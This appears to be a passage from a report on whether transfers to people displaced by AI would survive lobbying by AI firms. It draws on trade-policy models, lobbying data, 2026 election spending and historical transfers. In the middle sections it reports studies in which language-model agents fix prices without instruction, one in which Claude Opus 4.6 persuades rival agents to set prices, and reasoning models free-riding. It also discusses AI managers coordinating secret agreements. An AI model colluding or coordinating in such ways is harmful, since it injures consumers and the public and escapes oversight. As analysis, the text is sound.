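Premise 2 treats payers as numerous and passive because shoppers have rarely lobbied legislators to stop farm support. AI firms already employ hundreds of lobbyists, and if they don't want to pay a national tax that funds transfers to displaced people, they may have to persuade legislators to vote it down.

### When both sides have a lobby

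The model that economists most often use for such contests comes from Grossman and Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994). Interest groups offer the government campaign contributions that depend on which policy it chooses. The government wants contributions but also cares about voters' welfare, so it picks the policy that gives the largest value of

*C* + *aW*

Here *C* is total contributions, *W* is the welfare of all voters in dollars, and *a* is how much in contributions the government would give up to make voters one dollar better off.

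An organised group will contribute up to a dollar more for each extra dollar that a policy brings it. The government therefore gives a dollar gained by an organised group a weight of 1 + *a*, made up of 1 for the contribution and *a* for the welfare, but gives a dollar gained by anyone else a weight of only *a*.

Suppose a transfer of *T* billion dollars wastes *T*²/400 billion, so giving recipients 100 billion costs the payers 125 billion. If only the recipients have a lobby, the government gains *T* in contributions and loses *aT*²/400 through the waste, where *a* is the weight it puts on waste relative to contributions. Its best choice is *T* = 200/*a*, which is 100 billion when *a* is 2. If the payers also form a lobby, the two sides' offers cancel out and leave only the waste, so the government does best with no transfer. Both groups may keep contributing anyway, because a group that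 stopped would lose to the other.

Between farmers and shoppers, only the farmers, who receive the transfers, have a lobby. If only the AI firms had a lobby, displaced people would lose money, because the government in the model would gain by moving it from them to the firms.

That result assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that the government thinks a dollar does *w* times as much good for a displaced person as for a firm's owner. Recipients without a lobby then get something, even against organised payers, if

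*w* > 1 + 1/*a*

The government has to think the dollar does more than 1.5 times as much good if *a* is 2, but only 1.02 times as much if *a* is 50.

A lot therefore depends on *a*. The estimates in Goldberg and Maggi's *Protection for Sale* (1999) imply that *a* was large for US trade barriers in 1983. If the same were true of transfers, contributions from AI firms could block a transfer only if the government thought displaced people were only slightly needier than the firms' owners.

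But what looks like concern for the public in these estimates may be a stalemate between lobbies. As Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2005) point out in *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy*, other industries use about half of manufacturing output. A tariff on steel helps steelmakers but hurts carmakers, so a government lobbied by both may keep the tariff low even if it doesn't care about voters. In data from more than 40 countries, allowing for rival lobbies substantially changed the estimates of how much governments care about public welfare.

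### Sweet makers and cotton mills

Counter-lobbying, which is lobbying by payers to stop or shrink a transfer, could also explain some of the pattern in farm support. *Lobbying, Counterlobbying, and the Structure of Tariff Protection* (Cadot, de Melo and Olarreaga, 2004) extends Grossman and Helpman's model so that industries buy one another's products and compete for the same workers and capital, as Swinnen explains. The model predicts higher tariffs on more processed goods. For instance, flour mills will fight a tariff on wheat, while a tariff on biscuits mostly hurts shoppers, who have no lobby. The model also predicts that rich countries protect farming more than manufacturing and that poor countries do the reverse. Simulations of a typical rich and a typical poor economy broadly matched the tariffs in such countries.

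American sugar growers have faced counter-lobbying for decades. The government limits sugar imports, which keeps the US price above the world price, and companies that make sweets, biscuits and soft drinks pay much of the difference. These companies are large and can afford lobbyists, yet the House of Representatives rejected amendments to cut back the sugar programme by 221 votes to 206 in 2013 and by 278 to 137 in 2018.

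The growers probably won because they had more at stake. Sugar is only one of a chocolate maker's costs, and the company can pass some of that cost on to shoppers. The opposition also lost American soft-drink makers when they switched to corn syrup in the 1980s. The corn processor Archer Daniels Midland supported the sugar programme because expensive sugar helped it sell syrup.

Organised payers have also won. From the late 1830s, Manchester's cotton manufacturers, who wanted cheaper bread and lower wages, financed the Anti-Corn Law League. Its campaign, the wider franchise and a famine in Ireland all contributed to the repeal of the Corn Laws.

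AI firms facing a tax on their profits or shares would be more like the cotton manufacturers than the sweet makers, because the tax would be a large cost that they couldn't easily pass on. They would have less reason to oppose a general sales tax, since most of it would fall on people who buy other things. The choice of tax could therefore decide whether displaced people face an organised opponent, though this is an inference from farm and trade policy.

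### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Nobody can yet observe how AI-run firms behave in politics, but the companies that build AI have become much more politically active. According to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists of their own four years earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled in 2025 and OpenAI's rose by nearly 70 percent. The table combines these two sources with Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories*.

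| Federal lobbying, millions of dollars | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | almost 6 |
| Alphabet | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | almost 3 | 1.2 |

These five companies and Microsoft paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, about two for every three members of Congress. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more on lobbying in the third quarter than a year earlier.

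Many other businesses lobby on AI. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that the number of lobbyists working on it rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Of the 100 organisations that employed the most of these lobbyists, 91 were corporations or their trade groups. Bloomberg Government estimated that lobbyists earned almost 130 million dollars from AI work in 2025.

These sums are small beside the transfers that displaced people might need. Issue One counted 41.8 million dollars of lobbying by 11 large technology companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026. The 4-trillion-dollar transfer in Anthropic's extreme scenario would cost that much every five and a half minutes. Present spending is therefore a poor guide to how hard the companies would fight such a transfer. It does show that they already have the offices, contacts and staff for lobbying, which farmers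 took decades to build and displaced people don't have.

### The 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the US midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. These committees spent 79 million dollars on 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*), but they spent much of the money fighting one another.

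The network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave the same amount. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026) describes an effort to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who propose them. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's affiliated nonprofit, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections.

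The two networks' largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Opponents of regulation helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The AI super PACs did worse in November. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost them all. In South Carolina, one of its committees and an allied group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham. She lost by more than four points to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October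 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The results don't show that such money is useless. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of the Republicans the money supported might have lost anyway. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, which does little to change who wins. But this spending makes sense in Grossman and Helpman's model, where lobbies pay politicians already in office for policies.

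A large fund may also work as a threat. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that such committees get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them. In 2026 the industry spent 64 million dollars to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won, which will presumably make lawmakers less afraid of the next threat.

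The AI industry also did not spend as a bloc. Gage, using a different tracker from Sataua's, counts 27.9 million dollars from committees that want light regulation and 44.4 million from committees that want AI safety rules or limits on the industry's power. AI employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors supplied part of the larger sum. None of this spending was mainly about transfers, and companies that disagree about safety rules could still agree about a tax.

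A dispute in October 2026 suggests how that might happen. Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Although Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future were on opposite sides in the midterms, both had asked for a federal law limiting what states could do.

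### Would AI managers find it easier to cooperate?

People still run these companies. If AI systems ran them, the companies might act together more easily, partly because several could use copies of the same model.

Suppose 20 equal firms face a tax, and every $1 million spent on lobbying saves them $10 million in total. A firm that spends $1 million saves only $500,000 itself, so it would rather free-ride. But if all 20 managers are copies of one AI model and reason alike, they will probably all pay or all refuse. If they all pay, each firm spends $1 million and saves $10 million.

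The copies needn't be perfectly alike. If one firm's decision to pay makes each of the others more likely to pay by a probability *ρ*, its expected saving in millions is

0.5 × (1 + 19*ρ*)

This exceeds the cost of 1 million when *ρ* is greater than 1/19, or about 5 percent. But the calculation applies only if the manager treats its own choice as evidence of what the other copies will choose. A manager that counted only the effects its choice would cause would still refuse, and philosophers disagree about which way of deciding is rational. The copies would also have different owners, instructions and information, any of which could lead them to decide differently.

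AI managers could also bargain faster. If fifty firms share the cost of a campaign, any of the 1,225 pairs among them might quarrel over who pays more. Human executives could take months to settle this, while AI systems might do it in an afternoon. But each firm would still have an incentive to understate how much the tax affected it so that the others would pay more.

AI-run firms could also make commitments that others can check. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs that can read one another's code could cooperate even in a game played only once. For example, each firm could write a program that pays into a common fund if every other firm's program has exactly the same text, and nothing otherwise. No firm could then gain by changing its program, because the others would stop paying. This works only if each firm can prove that the program it shows is the one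 it runs.

Checkable programs would add little to ordinary lobbying, because firms can already sign contracts to pay dues to a trade association, and courts will enforce them. The programs would matter more for secret or illegal agreements, which no court would uphold.

Political material would also become cheaper to write. In an experiment published in 2023, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 7,000 American state legislators letters written by people and by the language model GPT-3. The reply rate for GPT-3's letters was less than two percentage points lower. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, but tailoring the message to each person had little effect.

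These tools would help AI firms, but they might help poorer groups more. A company that can pay 80 lobbyists already has people to write its letters and read legislation. Cheap software would give a small campaign some of the same abilities, though it wouldn't supply political contributions, jobs for former officials or private meetings.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Research on prices offers the best evidence that AI systems can cooperate without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two simple programs sell similar products in a simulated market. Each product cost 1 to make. Sellers who competed normally would charge about 1.47, and a cartel would charge about 1.92. The programs chose from 15 possible prices, saw only the previous round's prices, and learned by trial and error which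 choices paid best.

The programs had no way to communicate, but they learned to keep prices high. They typically earned between 70 and 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. They also learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far longer than most real sellers could wait. They also cooperated less when there were more sellers. Their share of the cartel's extra profit fell to 64 percent with three programs and 56 percent with four.

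Language models need less time because they already know a lot about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put copies of GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, but prices settled above the competitive level. Reminding the models that a lower price usually sells more brought prices down, but not to the competitive level. Small differences in instructions could therefore matter a lot when firms run on the same model.

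A 2026 test by Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents, more closely resembled a contest between AI-run firms. Each model ran a simulated vending machine and could email its competitors. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded the other three to fix prices at $2.50 for most items and $3 for water.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. In local markets with only two stations, profit margins didn't change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent when both did. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

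Firms find it harder to coordinate lobbying than prices. A petrol station can see at once that its rival has cut the price, and can punish it by doing the same. An AI firm may not know how much another firm has spent on lobbying, and it has no obvious way to punish one that spent nothing, since every firm benefits if the tax fails. Price collusion also requires only a few sellers in one market to cooperate, while a tax might fall on thousands of firms in unrelated businesses.

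Public goods games are closer to the lobbying problem. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally, so everyone does best if all contribute, but each player gains by holding back. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in such a game. Several ordinary models kept contributing a lot, while models trained to reason at length before answering often became free-riders. Better reasoning may have helped them see that they could gain by letting others contribute. These models are now old, so it isn't clear whether the most capable AI managers would do the same.

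Two studies from November 2026 also found that groups of agents can work together badly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which people shared a resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. AI-run firms with separate owners would be in the first situation, with each agent looking after its own firm. An agent working for a whole industry might do better, but the owners would first have to agree to let it spend their money.

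Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or left them to others. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help. The study was about safety, not paying for a common campaign, but it suggests that AI-run firms would need something like a trade association, and that putting their managers in touch with one another wouldn't be enough.

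### When a firm would fight alone

A few very large taxpayers may not need to cooperate to oppose a tax. Suppose five equal firms bear all of a tax that takes $350 billion a year, about what Sanders's proposed fund would pay out, so that each pays $70 billion. One firm could spend as much as all the AI super PACs did in 2026 and expect to save more than that within a year if the spending lowered the chance of the tax passing by just over a tenth of a percentage point.

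This reasoning soon fails as the number of payers grows. If the tax fell equally on a thousand shareholders, each would pay 350 million dollars, and spending 79 million would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of the tax passing by nearly 23 percentage points. If it fell equally on a million AI-run firms, each would pay 350,000 dollars, and none would spend 79 million even to be certain of defeating it. Displaced people should therefore worry most about an industry with a few dominant firms, which roughly describes the AI industry now. AI management would make the biggest difference where there were so many payers that they had to act together.

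Farm support survives partly because the people who pay for it don't know how much they lose, but AI managers might be much better informed. If reading and analysing a tax bill takes 2,000 dollars of a human manager's time, a firm that stands to lose 500 dollars from it won't bother. An AI manager might do the same work for 2 dollars. The firm would then know what it stood to lose, though it would still be tempted to let others do the lobbying.

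A rich economy does not make payers less willing to fight either. Even if growth shrank a fixed transfer to 0.6 percent of output, stopping it would save the payers just as many dollars. A person may ignore a loss of 0.6 percent of his income, but a firm that compares what it spends on lobbying with what it saves has no reason to.

### Rivals, courts and values

Competition could divide the firms that would pay for transfers. A tax on tokens would hurt a firm that sells access to its model more than one that sells chips, while a tax on data centres' electricity would hurt firms that own data centres more than those that rent them. Each firm could save money by shifting the tax onto another instead of opposing it outright. A large firm might welcome a tax that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Displaced people could use these divisions by proposing a tax that at least one powerful firm preferred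 to the alternatives.

Antitrust law restricts what competitors can do together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together. They evidently thought that doing so without one might break the law.

American companies don't need an antitrust exemption to lobby together. In the 1950s a group of railroads paid for a publicity campaign for laws against their competitors, the trucking companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, doesn't forbid competitors to seek legislation together, even when they hope to damage a rival. AI firms could rely on the same rule to fight a tax.

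AI-run firms couldn't lawfully agree to stop serving a country until it repealed the tax. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused new cases from poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court later held that this was an illegal boycott, although the lawyers were trying to influence a government. But a firm may decide by itself to invest elsewhere, and antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement. The pricing experiments suggest that AI managers might all withdraw investment at the same time without agreeing to.

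AI managers might also refuse to help firms organise against transfers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, because such attempts have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, and Claude can see itself as one of those "many hands". An AI manager with these values might refuse to bribe officials or rig an election, but it would probably agree to lobby lawfully against a tax, since companies do this routinely.

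A model could go further and favour transfers, either because its makers trained it to care about displaced people or because its owner told it to. Some owners might, as Amodei has already suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income. But if the model managing a firm declined to fight a costly tax, the firm's owners could replace it with another model, and would have a reason to. Values that favoured transfers would protect displaced people only if the law stopped owners from choosing a model without them, or if most of the leading models had them. The companies that train those models would be among those paying for the transfers.

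## How long transfers last after a group loses its leverage

Displaced people would have the most leverage early on but need the money most later, so a transfer would have to outlast the leverage that won it. Premise 5 is that it would, because farm support has lasted. As Anderson and colleagues point out, the EU still spent 40 percent of its budget on farm policy in 2013, when farming was already a tiny part of its economy. But Europe's farmers still had votes, land and allies in the food industry, so their record can't show what happens to a group that has lost nearly all its leverage.

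### Why policies outlive their causes

American farm programmes began as help for poor farmers and continued after farmers had become richer than the taxpayers who supported them. The usual explanation is that people who receive a subsidy will defend it. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) considers this explanation incomplete. Farmers who can organise well enough to keep a subsidy could presumably have won it from scratch, so the explanation also has to show why already having the subsidy would make them more willing to fight for it.

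Coate and Morris suggest that people make investments that rely on a policy. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year from exports. If it made goods for the home market instead, it would earn 120 with a tariff and 80 without one, and switching in either direction costs 10. A firm that still exports would pay up to 10 for a tariff, because it could then switch and earn 110. But if an earlier tariff has already led the firm to switch, it earns 120 while the tariff lasts and only 90 if it has to switch back, so it would pay up to 30 to keep the tariff. A government that wanted 20 in political contributions would therefore not introduce the tariff but would keep an existing one.

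Displaced people would make commitments of this kind too. They might sign leases, have children and let their old skills lapse because they expected the payments to continue. They would then want the payments more, but they would have little to offer a politician except part of the payments themselves. Coate and Morris also assume that the people who bear the cost can't lobby, and they acknowledge that a wasteful policy would not pass if those people could. AI firms can lobby, so this explanation gives less reason to expect lasting transfers for displaced people than for farmers.

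*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) shows that uncertainty can also keep a policy in place. Suppose 60 of 100 voters work in an industry that a tariff protects. If the government abolished the tariff, the 40 voters outside the industry would each gain 200 dollars, as would 20 of the protected workers, who would find better jobs. The other 40 protected workers would each lose 200 dollars. Most voters would end up better off, but no protected worker knows in advance whether he will be one of the 20 who gain. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 200 dollars and a two-in-three chance of losing 200, an average loss of about 67 dollars, so all 60 vote to keep the tariff.

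Voters can also make the opposite mistake and approve a reform that most of them come to regret. But they can reverse it when they see the results, whereas they never find out how a rejected reform would have affected them. Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade and then became its firmest defenders.

This bias protects a transfer only while people are unsure how they would do without it. Someone who lives on a basic income and has no prospect of work knows how they would do, and so does a large shareholder who pays for it. The bias also favours whatever policy already exists, so it would work against displaced people until they had won their transfer.

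Another explanation concerns the price of assets. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, argues that a transfer often benefits only its first recipients. The first students at South Carolina's state university gained from their degrees because few people had one. More students then enrolled until a degree was worth no more than going straight to work. By then the university cost the state money without making students better off, but closing it would still have hurt those who had enrolled.

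Farm support works similarly when it raises the price of land. Suppose a subsidy adds 100 dollars a year to what an acre earns. If the landowner kept all of it and buyers expected it to last forever, at 7 percent interest the acre would sell for about 1,400 dollars more. A farmer who bought it at that price would earn only a normal return, but would lose about 1,400 dollars if the subsidy ended.

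The actual effect was probably smaller. Reinsel and Krenz (1972), in *Capitalization of Farm Program Benefits into Land Values*, estimated that perhaps a third to a half of the short-term earnings from US farm programmes went to land, and found that buyers discounted these earnings at 1.5 to 3 times the mortgage rate. With a 7 percent mortgage, the acre would then gain about 160 to 480 dollars. Buyers probably used such high discount rates partly because they doubted the support would last.

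Nobody can buy another person's basic income, so no buyer would lose money if it ended. Lenders could have a stake in keeping it if people borrowed against their future payments. But Epoch AI notes that governments might ban such borrowing, as the US does for Social Security, to stop people from impoverishing themselves. A ban would also remove the lenders' reason to defend the payments.

The political scientist Paul Pierson offers the most encouraging theory for displaced people, because it deals with programmes whose original supporters had grown weak. In *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, Pierson (1996) studied attempts to cut social spending in Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden. Trade unions had done much to build these welfare states and had since declined, yet he found hardly any radical cuts. Even unemployment benefits, which had few defenders apart from unions,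 often held up. In 12 of 20 rich countries, they replaced a larger share of lost pay in 1991 than their average in either the 1970s or the 1980s.

Pierson's explanation is that large programmes gain new defenders, the people who receive the benefits and the people who are paid to provide them. In many countries these groups made up almost half the electorate. Voters also punish politicians for losses more than they reward them for equal gains, so a politician who moves 100 dollars from one voter to another probably loses support.

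Governments can cut benefits more easily when they are far ahead of the opposition, when a budget crisis lets them present the cuts as a rescue, when they can change the rules for making such decisions, or when voters don't notice. Cuts that voters don't notice might work well in an AI-run economy. If a government fixes a payment in dollars and prices rise by 3 percent a year, the payment loses half its value in about 23 years without anyone voting for a cut. If the payment keeps up with prices but the economy grows by 15 percent a year, its share of output halves in about five years.

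The pensioners and patients Pierson studied could still vote, so his findings apply only if elections continue to matter. Displaced people might also have fewer allies among the workers who provide services and benefits. Today a cut in health spending threatens nurses and administrators as well as patients. If AI systems did the nursing and sent out the payments, few human jobs would depend on these programmes.

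### A group nobody can join

The form of a transfer can also affect how long it lasts. Economists have long wondered why farmers ask for high prices, which lead them to grow too much food, when cash would give them the same income at a lower cost to everyone else. *Inefficient Redistribution* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) suggests that farmers want to keep up their numbers. A high wheat price rewards anyone who grows wheat, so it attracts young people to farming in a way that a cash grant to existing farmers does not.

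Suppose 100 farmers can win 100,000 dollars this year. They can win the same amount next year only if ten young people join them, because otherwise the rest of the electorate will outgrow them. Each recruit needs 2,000 dollars to choose farming over a better job. If the farmers keep all the money, they get 1,000 dollars each this year and nothing next year. If they pay for recruits, they get 800 dollars each this year and, after sharing with the newcomers, about 909 next year. The recruits would have produced more elsewhere, so the country is poorer.

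The farmers would have no reason to recruit if the government could make a binding promise to pay them next year, if they were far too few to win anything, or if they were so numerous that their power was safe. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect the most wasteful aid to go to groups whose power is in doubt.

In the early 1960s, owners of large French farms fought a plan to lower prices and consolidate small farms, partly because many small farmers meant many votes. A 1995 French law set a goal of 15,000 new young farmers a year. These examples suggest that farm leaders cared about how many farmers there were, but it is less clear that having more farmers brought them more money. Support for farmers in rich countries rose for decades while their number fell, and Acemoglu and Robinson admit that groups could grow because they are powerful, rather than become powerful because they grow.

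Acemoglu and Robinson don't discuss a group that outsiders can't join, so applying their theory to humans is an inference. Humanity grows only through births. If AI systems could vote, humans would be like farmers whose share of the electorate is falling, but they couldn't add members fast enough to keep up with AI voters that can be copied. They could protect their share only by limiting the number of AI voters.

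Humans would have one advantage as a closed group, since cash for every human wouldn't attract newcomers who dilute the payments. Humans would also have no reason to demand a more wasteful form of aid to keep up their numbers, so they could ask for whatever form cost the payers least.

Automation would steadily reduce the number of workers whom employers still need. These workers might prefer subsidies for human jobs to cash, even if AI could do the work better. Subsidized jobs would preserve the workplaces that unions need, but workers would keep little of their power to strike if AI could do the work just as cheaply.

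### What happened to five transfers

The cases below aren't a random sample, and the recipients didn't all lose leverage to the same extent. But the cases differ in ways that help show what protects a transfer.

| | What the government promised | What changed | How long payment lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese samurai | Hereditary stipends, by custom | Conscripts could replace them as soldiers from 1873 | Three more years as stipends, then about 30 as bonds | Forced conversion into bonds in 1876 |
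| Indian princes | Tax-free incomes, guaranteed in the constitution | They gave up their states in 1947–49 | Just over 20 years | Constitutional amendment in 1971 |
| German coal miners | Subsidies, through a series of laws and agreements | Oil and imported coal undercut them from the late 1950s | About 60 years | Phase-out agreed in 2007 and completed in 2018 |
| New Zealand farmers | Price support and cheap loans, by ordinary law | A new government faced a currency crisis in 1984 | A few more years at most | The government withdrew nearly all support |
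| Alaskans | A yearly dividend, by ordinary law | The state's oil revenue collapsed after 2014 | In full from 1982 to 2015 | The governor halved it in 2016; smaller payments continue |

The samurai are the clearest case of a group that lost its usefulness. These hereditary warriors received stipends from their lords, mostly in rice. When the government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, the national treasury had to take over the payments, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend(300Yen)*. By about 1873, when the government introduced conscription, the stipends took up as much as half of state revenue, according to Samurai Archives.

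In December 1873 the government let samurai with small stipends exchange them for a lump sum, half in cash and half in certificates. It also began to tax the stipends. It extended the offer to all samurai in 1874 and made the exchange compulsory in 1876, according to *Samurai disestablished*.

The bonds were worth between 5 and 14 times the yearly stipend and paid 5 to 7 percent interest, with better terms for smaller stipends. A samurai who got 14 years' stipend at 7 percent kept 98 percent of his income, while one who got 5 years' stipend at 5 percent kept a quarter. Poorer samurai were far more numerous, so giving them better terms fits the idea that governments pay to prevent revolt, though a government that cared about hardship would have done the same. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and an army made up largely of conscripts defeated them.

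The government kept honouring the bonds for decades after the samurai had lost their military importance, perhaps partly because many of the bonds no longer belonged to samurai. Some had sold theirs and others had used them to found banks, so a default would have hurt investors and the government's credit. Turning the transfer into property therefore protected the payments better than it protected the samurai who were meant to live on them. Inflation in the late 1870s also reduced what the interest could buy.

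India's princes had a stronger written promise. They had ruled more than 500 states under the British, and when they joined independent India, the new constitution guaranteed them tax-free incomes called privy purses. By 1970 these cost about 48 million rupees a year, less than a tenth of a rupee per Indian. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi still tried to abolish them. Her constitutional amendment failed by one vote in the upper house in 1970, and the Supreme Court struck down the presidential order she issued instead. She then won a large majority in the 1971 election and that December passed an amendment abolishing the purses.

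The constitution delayed the princes' loss by about a year. Their case also suggests that a low cost per payer isn't reliable protection, since hardly any transfer could cost less. Few voters sympathized with princes, and abolishing the purses let the government show it was on the side of the poor. Displaced people would be more sympathetic recipients, but a constitutional guarantee would protect them only while opponents lacked the votes to amend it.

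German coal miners had no such guarantee and did much better. Their industry employed about 600,000 people in 1957, before oil and cheap imported coal made most German mines uncompetitive. The government kept the mines open for another six decades. A levy on electricity bills covered part of the cost for about 20 years, until the Constitutional Court ruled against it in 1994. By 2007 the subsidies came to roughly 2.5 billion euros a year for about 33,000 jobs, or about 75,000 euros per job.

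The miners lost their economic importance but kept other leverage. Many lived close together in the Ruhr, a large industrial region where both main parties wanted their votes, and their union had seats on the companies' boards. They also used this leverage to negotiate how the subsidies would end. The 2007 agreement gave them 11 years' notice and avoided compulsory layoffs, mostly through early retirement and moving miners between mines. This was affordable because few miners were left and most could retire, but the number of displaced humans wouldn't shrink to nothing through retirement.

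New Zealand's farmers lost their support even though they still produced most of the country's exports. In 1984 support was worth roughly a third of the value of farm output, and much of it was only about a decade old. The Labour Party won an election that July during a currency crisis. Most farmers voted for its rivals, so it had little to lose by cutting their subsidies. Pierson thinks a crisis and a low electoral risk are two of the conditions that make cuts possible, though he regards New Zealand's reforms as an exception among rich countries.

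Land prices fell steeply, as one would expect if they had included the value of the subsidies, and farmers marched on parliament. But only about 1 percent of farms went out of business, far fewer than officials had feared. The subsidies have never come back. This supports Fernandez and Rodrik's idea that people can come to accept a reform they opposed, but it also means a transfer may be very hard to regain once a government ends it. Farmers could accept the loss because they still had lamb and butter to sell. People who lived entirely on a transfer couldn't adapt in the same way.

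Alaska's dividend is the closest of the five to a universal income. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund, and since 1982 it has paid every eligible resident a yearly share of the earnings. The constitution protects the fund's capital, but an ordinary law sets the dividend. After oil prices collapsed, the state, which had no income tax, had a large deficit. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The next year, the state's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature had to approve the money annually.

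Almost every voter in Alaska received the dividend. In 2018 they elected a governor who promised to restore it in full, but the legislature kept it below the amount set by the formula every year through 2025, when it was 1,000 dollars. Alaskans also wanted schools and roads, and most didn't want an income tax. A human majority could similarly lose part of its transfer without losing any elections if the same money had to pay for other things people wanted.

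Thirty years before the 2016 cut, Tullock suggested that Alaska could have given each resident a certificate for a fixed share of the state's future oil royalties, which the owner could keep or sell. He was mainly concerned about newcomers, because a payment to all residents would attract people until living in Alaska was no better than living in Seattle. But certificates would also have made the cut much harder, since the state would have had to seize property rather than leave an item out of its budget.

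### A forecast that American farm aid would fade

In August 2018 RANE, a political risk analysis company, predicted that American farmers would slowly lose influence. The government had just announced $12 billion in emergency aid for farmers hurt by foreign tariffs, but RANE thought longer-term aid would be "harder to come by". Farms were becoming fewer and larger, so fewer voters had a stake in them, and agribusiness accounted for a falling share of lobbying. The farm bill, which funds both farm aid and food assistance for poor people, was also shifting toward food assistance, whose share of the bill's spending rose from 63 percent in the 2008 version to 80 percent in the 2014 version.

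The prediction about aid was wrong. The government announced up to $16 billion more in 2019. Direct payments, adjusted for inflation, roughly tripled between 2018 and 2020, when pandemic aid added to them. By 2024 they had fallen below their 2018 level, but the official forecast for 2026 is more than twice that level. Much of the money has been emergency aid, which Congress or the administration must approve each time. But in July 2025 the same law that cut food assistance also raised the guaranteed prices that trigger regular payments.

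RANE was more accurate about influence. Farm groups objected to the tariffs in 2018 but couldn't stop them, and much of the aid since then has compensated farmers for trade disputes they didn't want. A group can evidently lose a policy fight and still get paid. This resembles the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people live well but have little say.

Farmers have kept some electoral leverage, so their success since 2018 doesn't show that transfers survive a complete loss of it. RANE noted that a small number of farmers could affect the election result in states such as Wisconsin, and that this partly explained the emergency aid. Farmers still had that power after their numbers had fallen for a century.

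### From charity to an off switch

Displaced people could try to make up for lost leverage by owning or controlling part of the AI-run economy. In Epoch AI's comparison of proposals for doing this, Phil Trammell and Anson Ho rank each one by how much control it gives people over capital.

Philanthropy gives people no control, since they receive only what the owners of the machines choose to give. A basic income gives them a little, because they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate the owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can vote as a shareholder on how firms behave and collect dividends even from firms that move abroad. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares and receives the dividends directly, not through the state. People would have the most control if they owned the machines themselves and had a device that could direct, shut down or destroy them.

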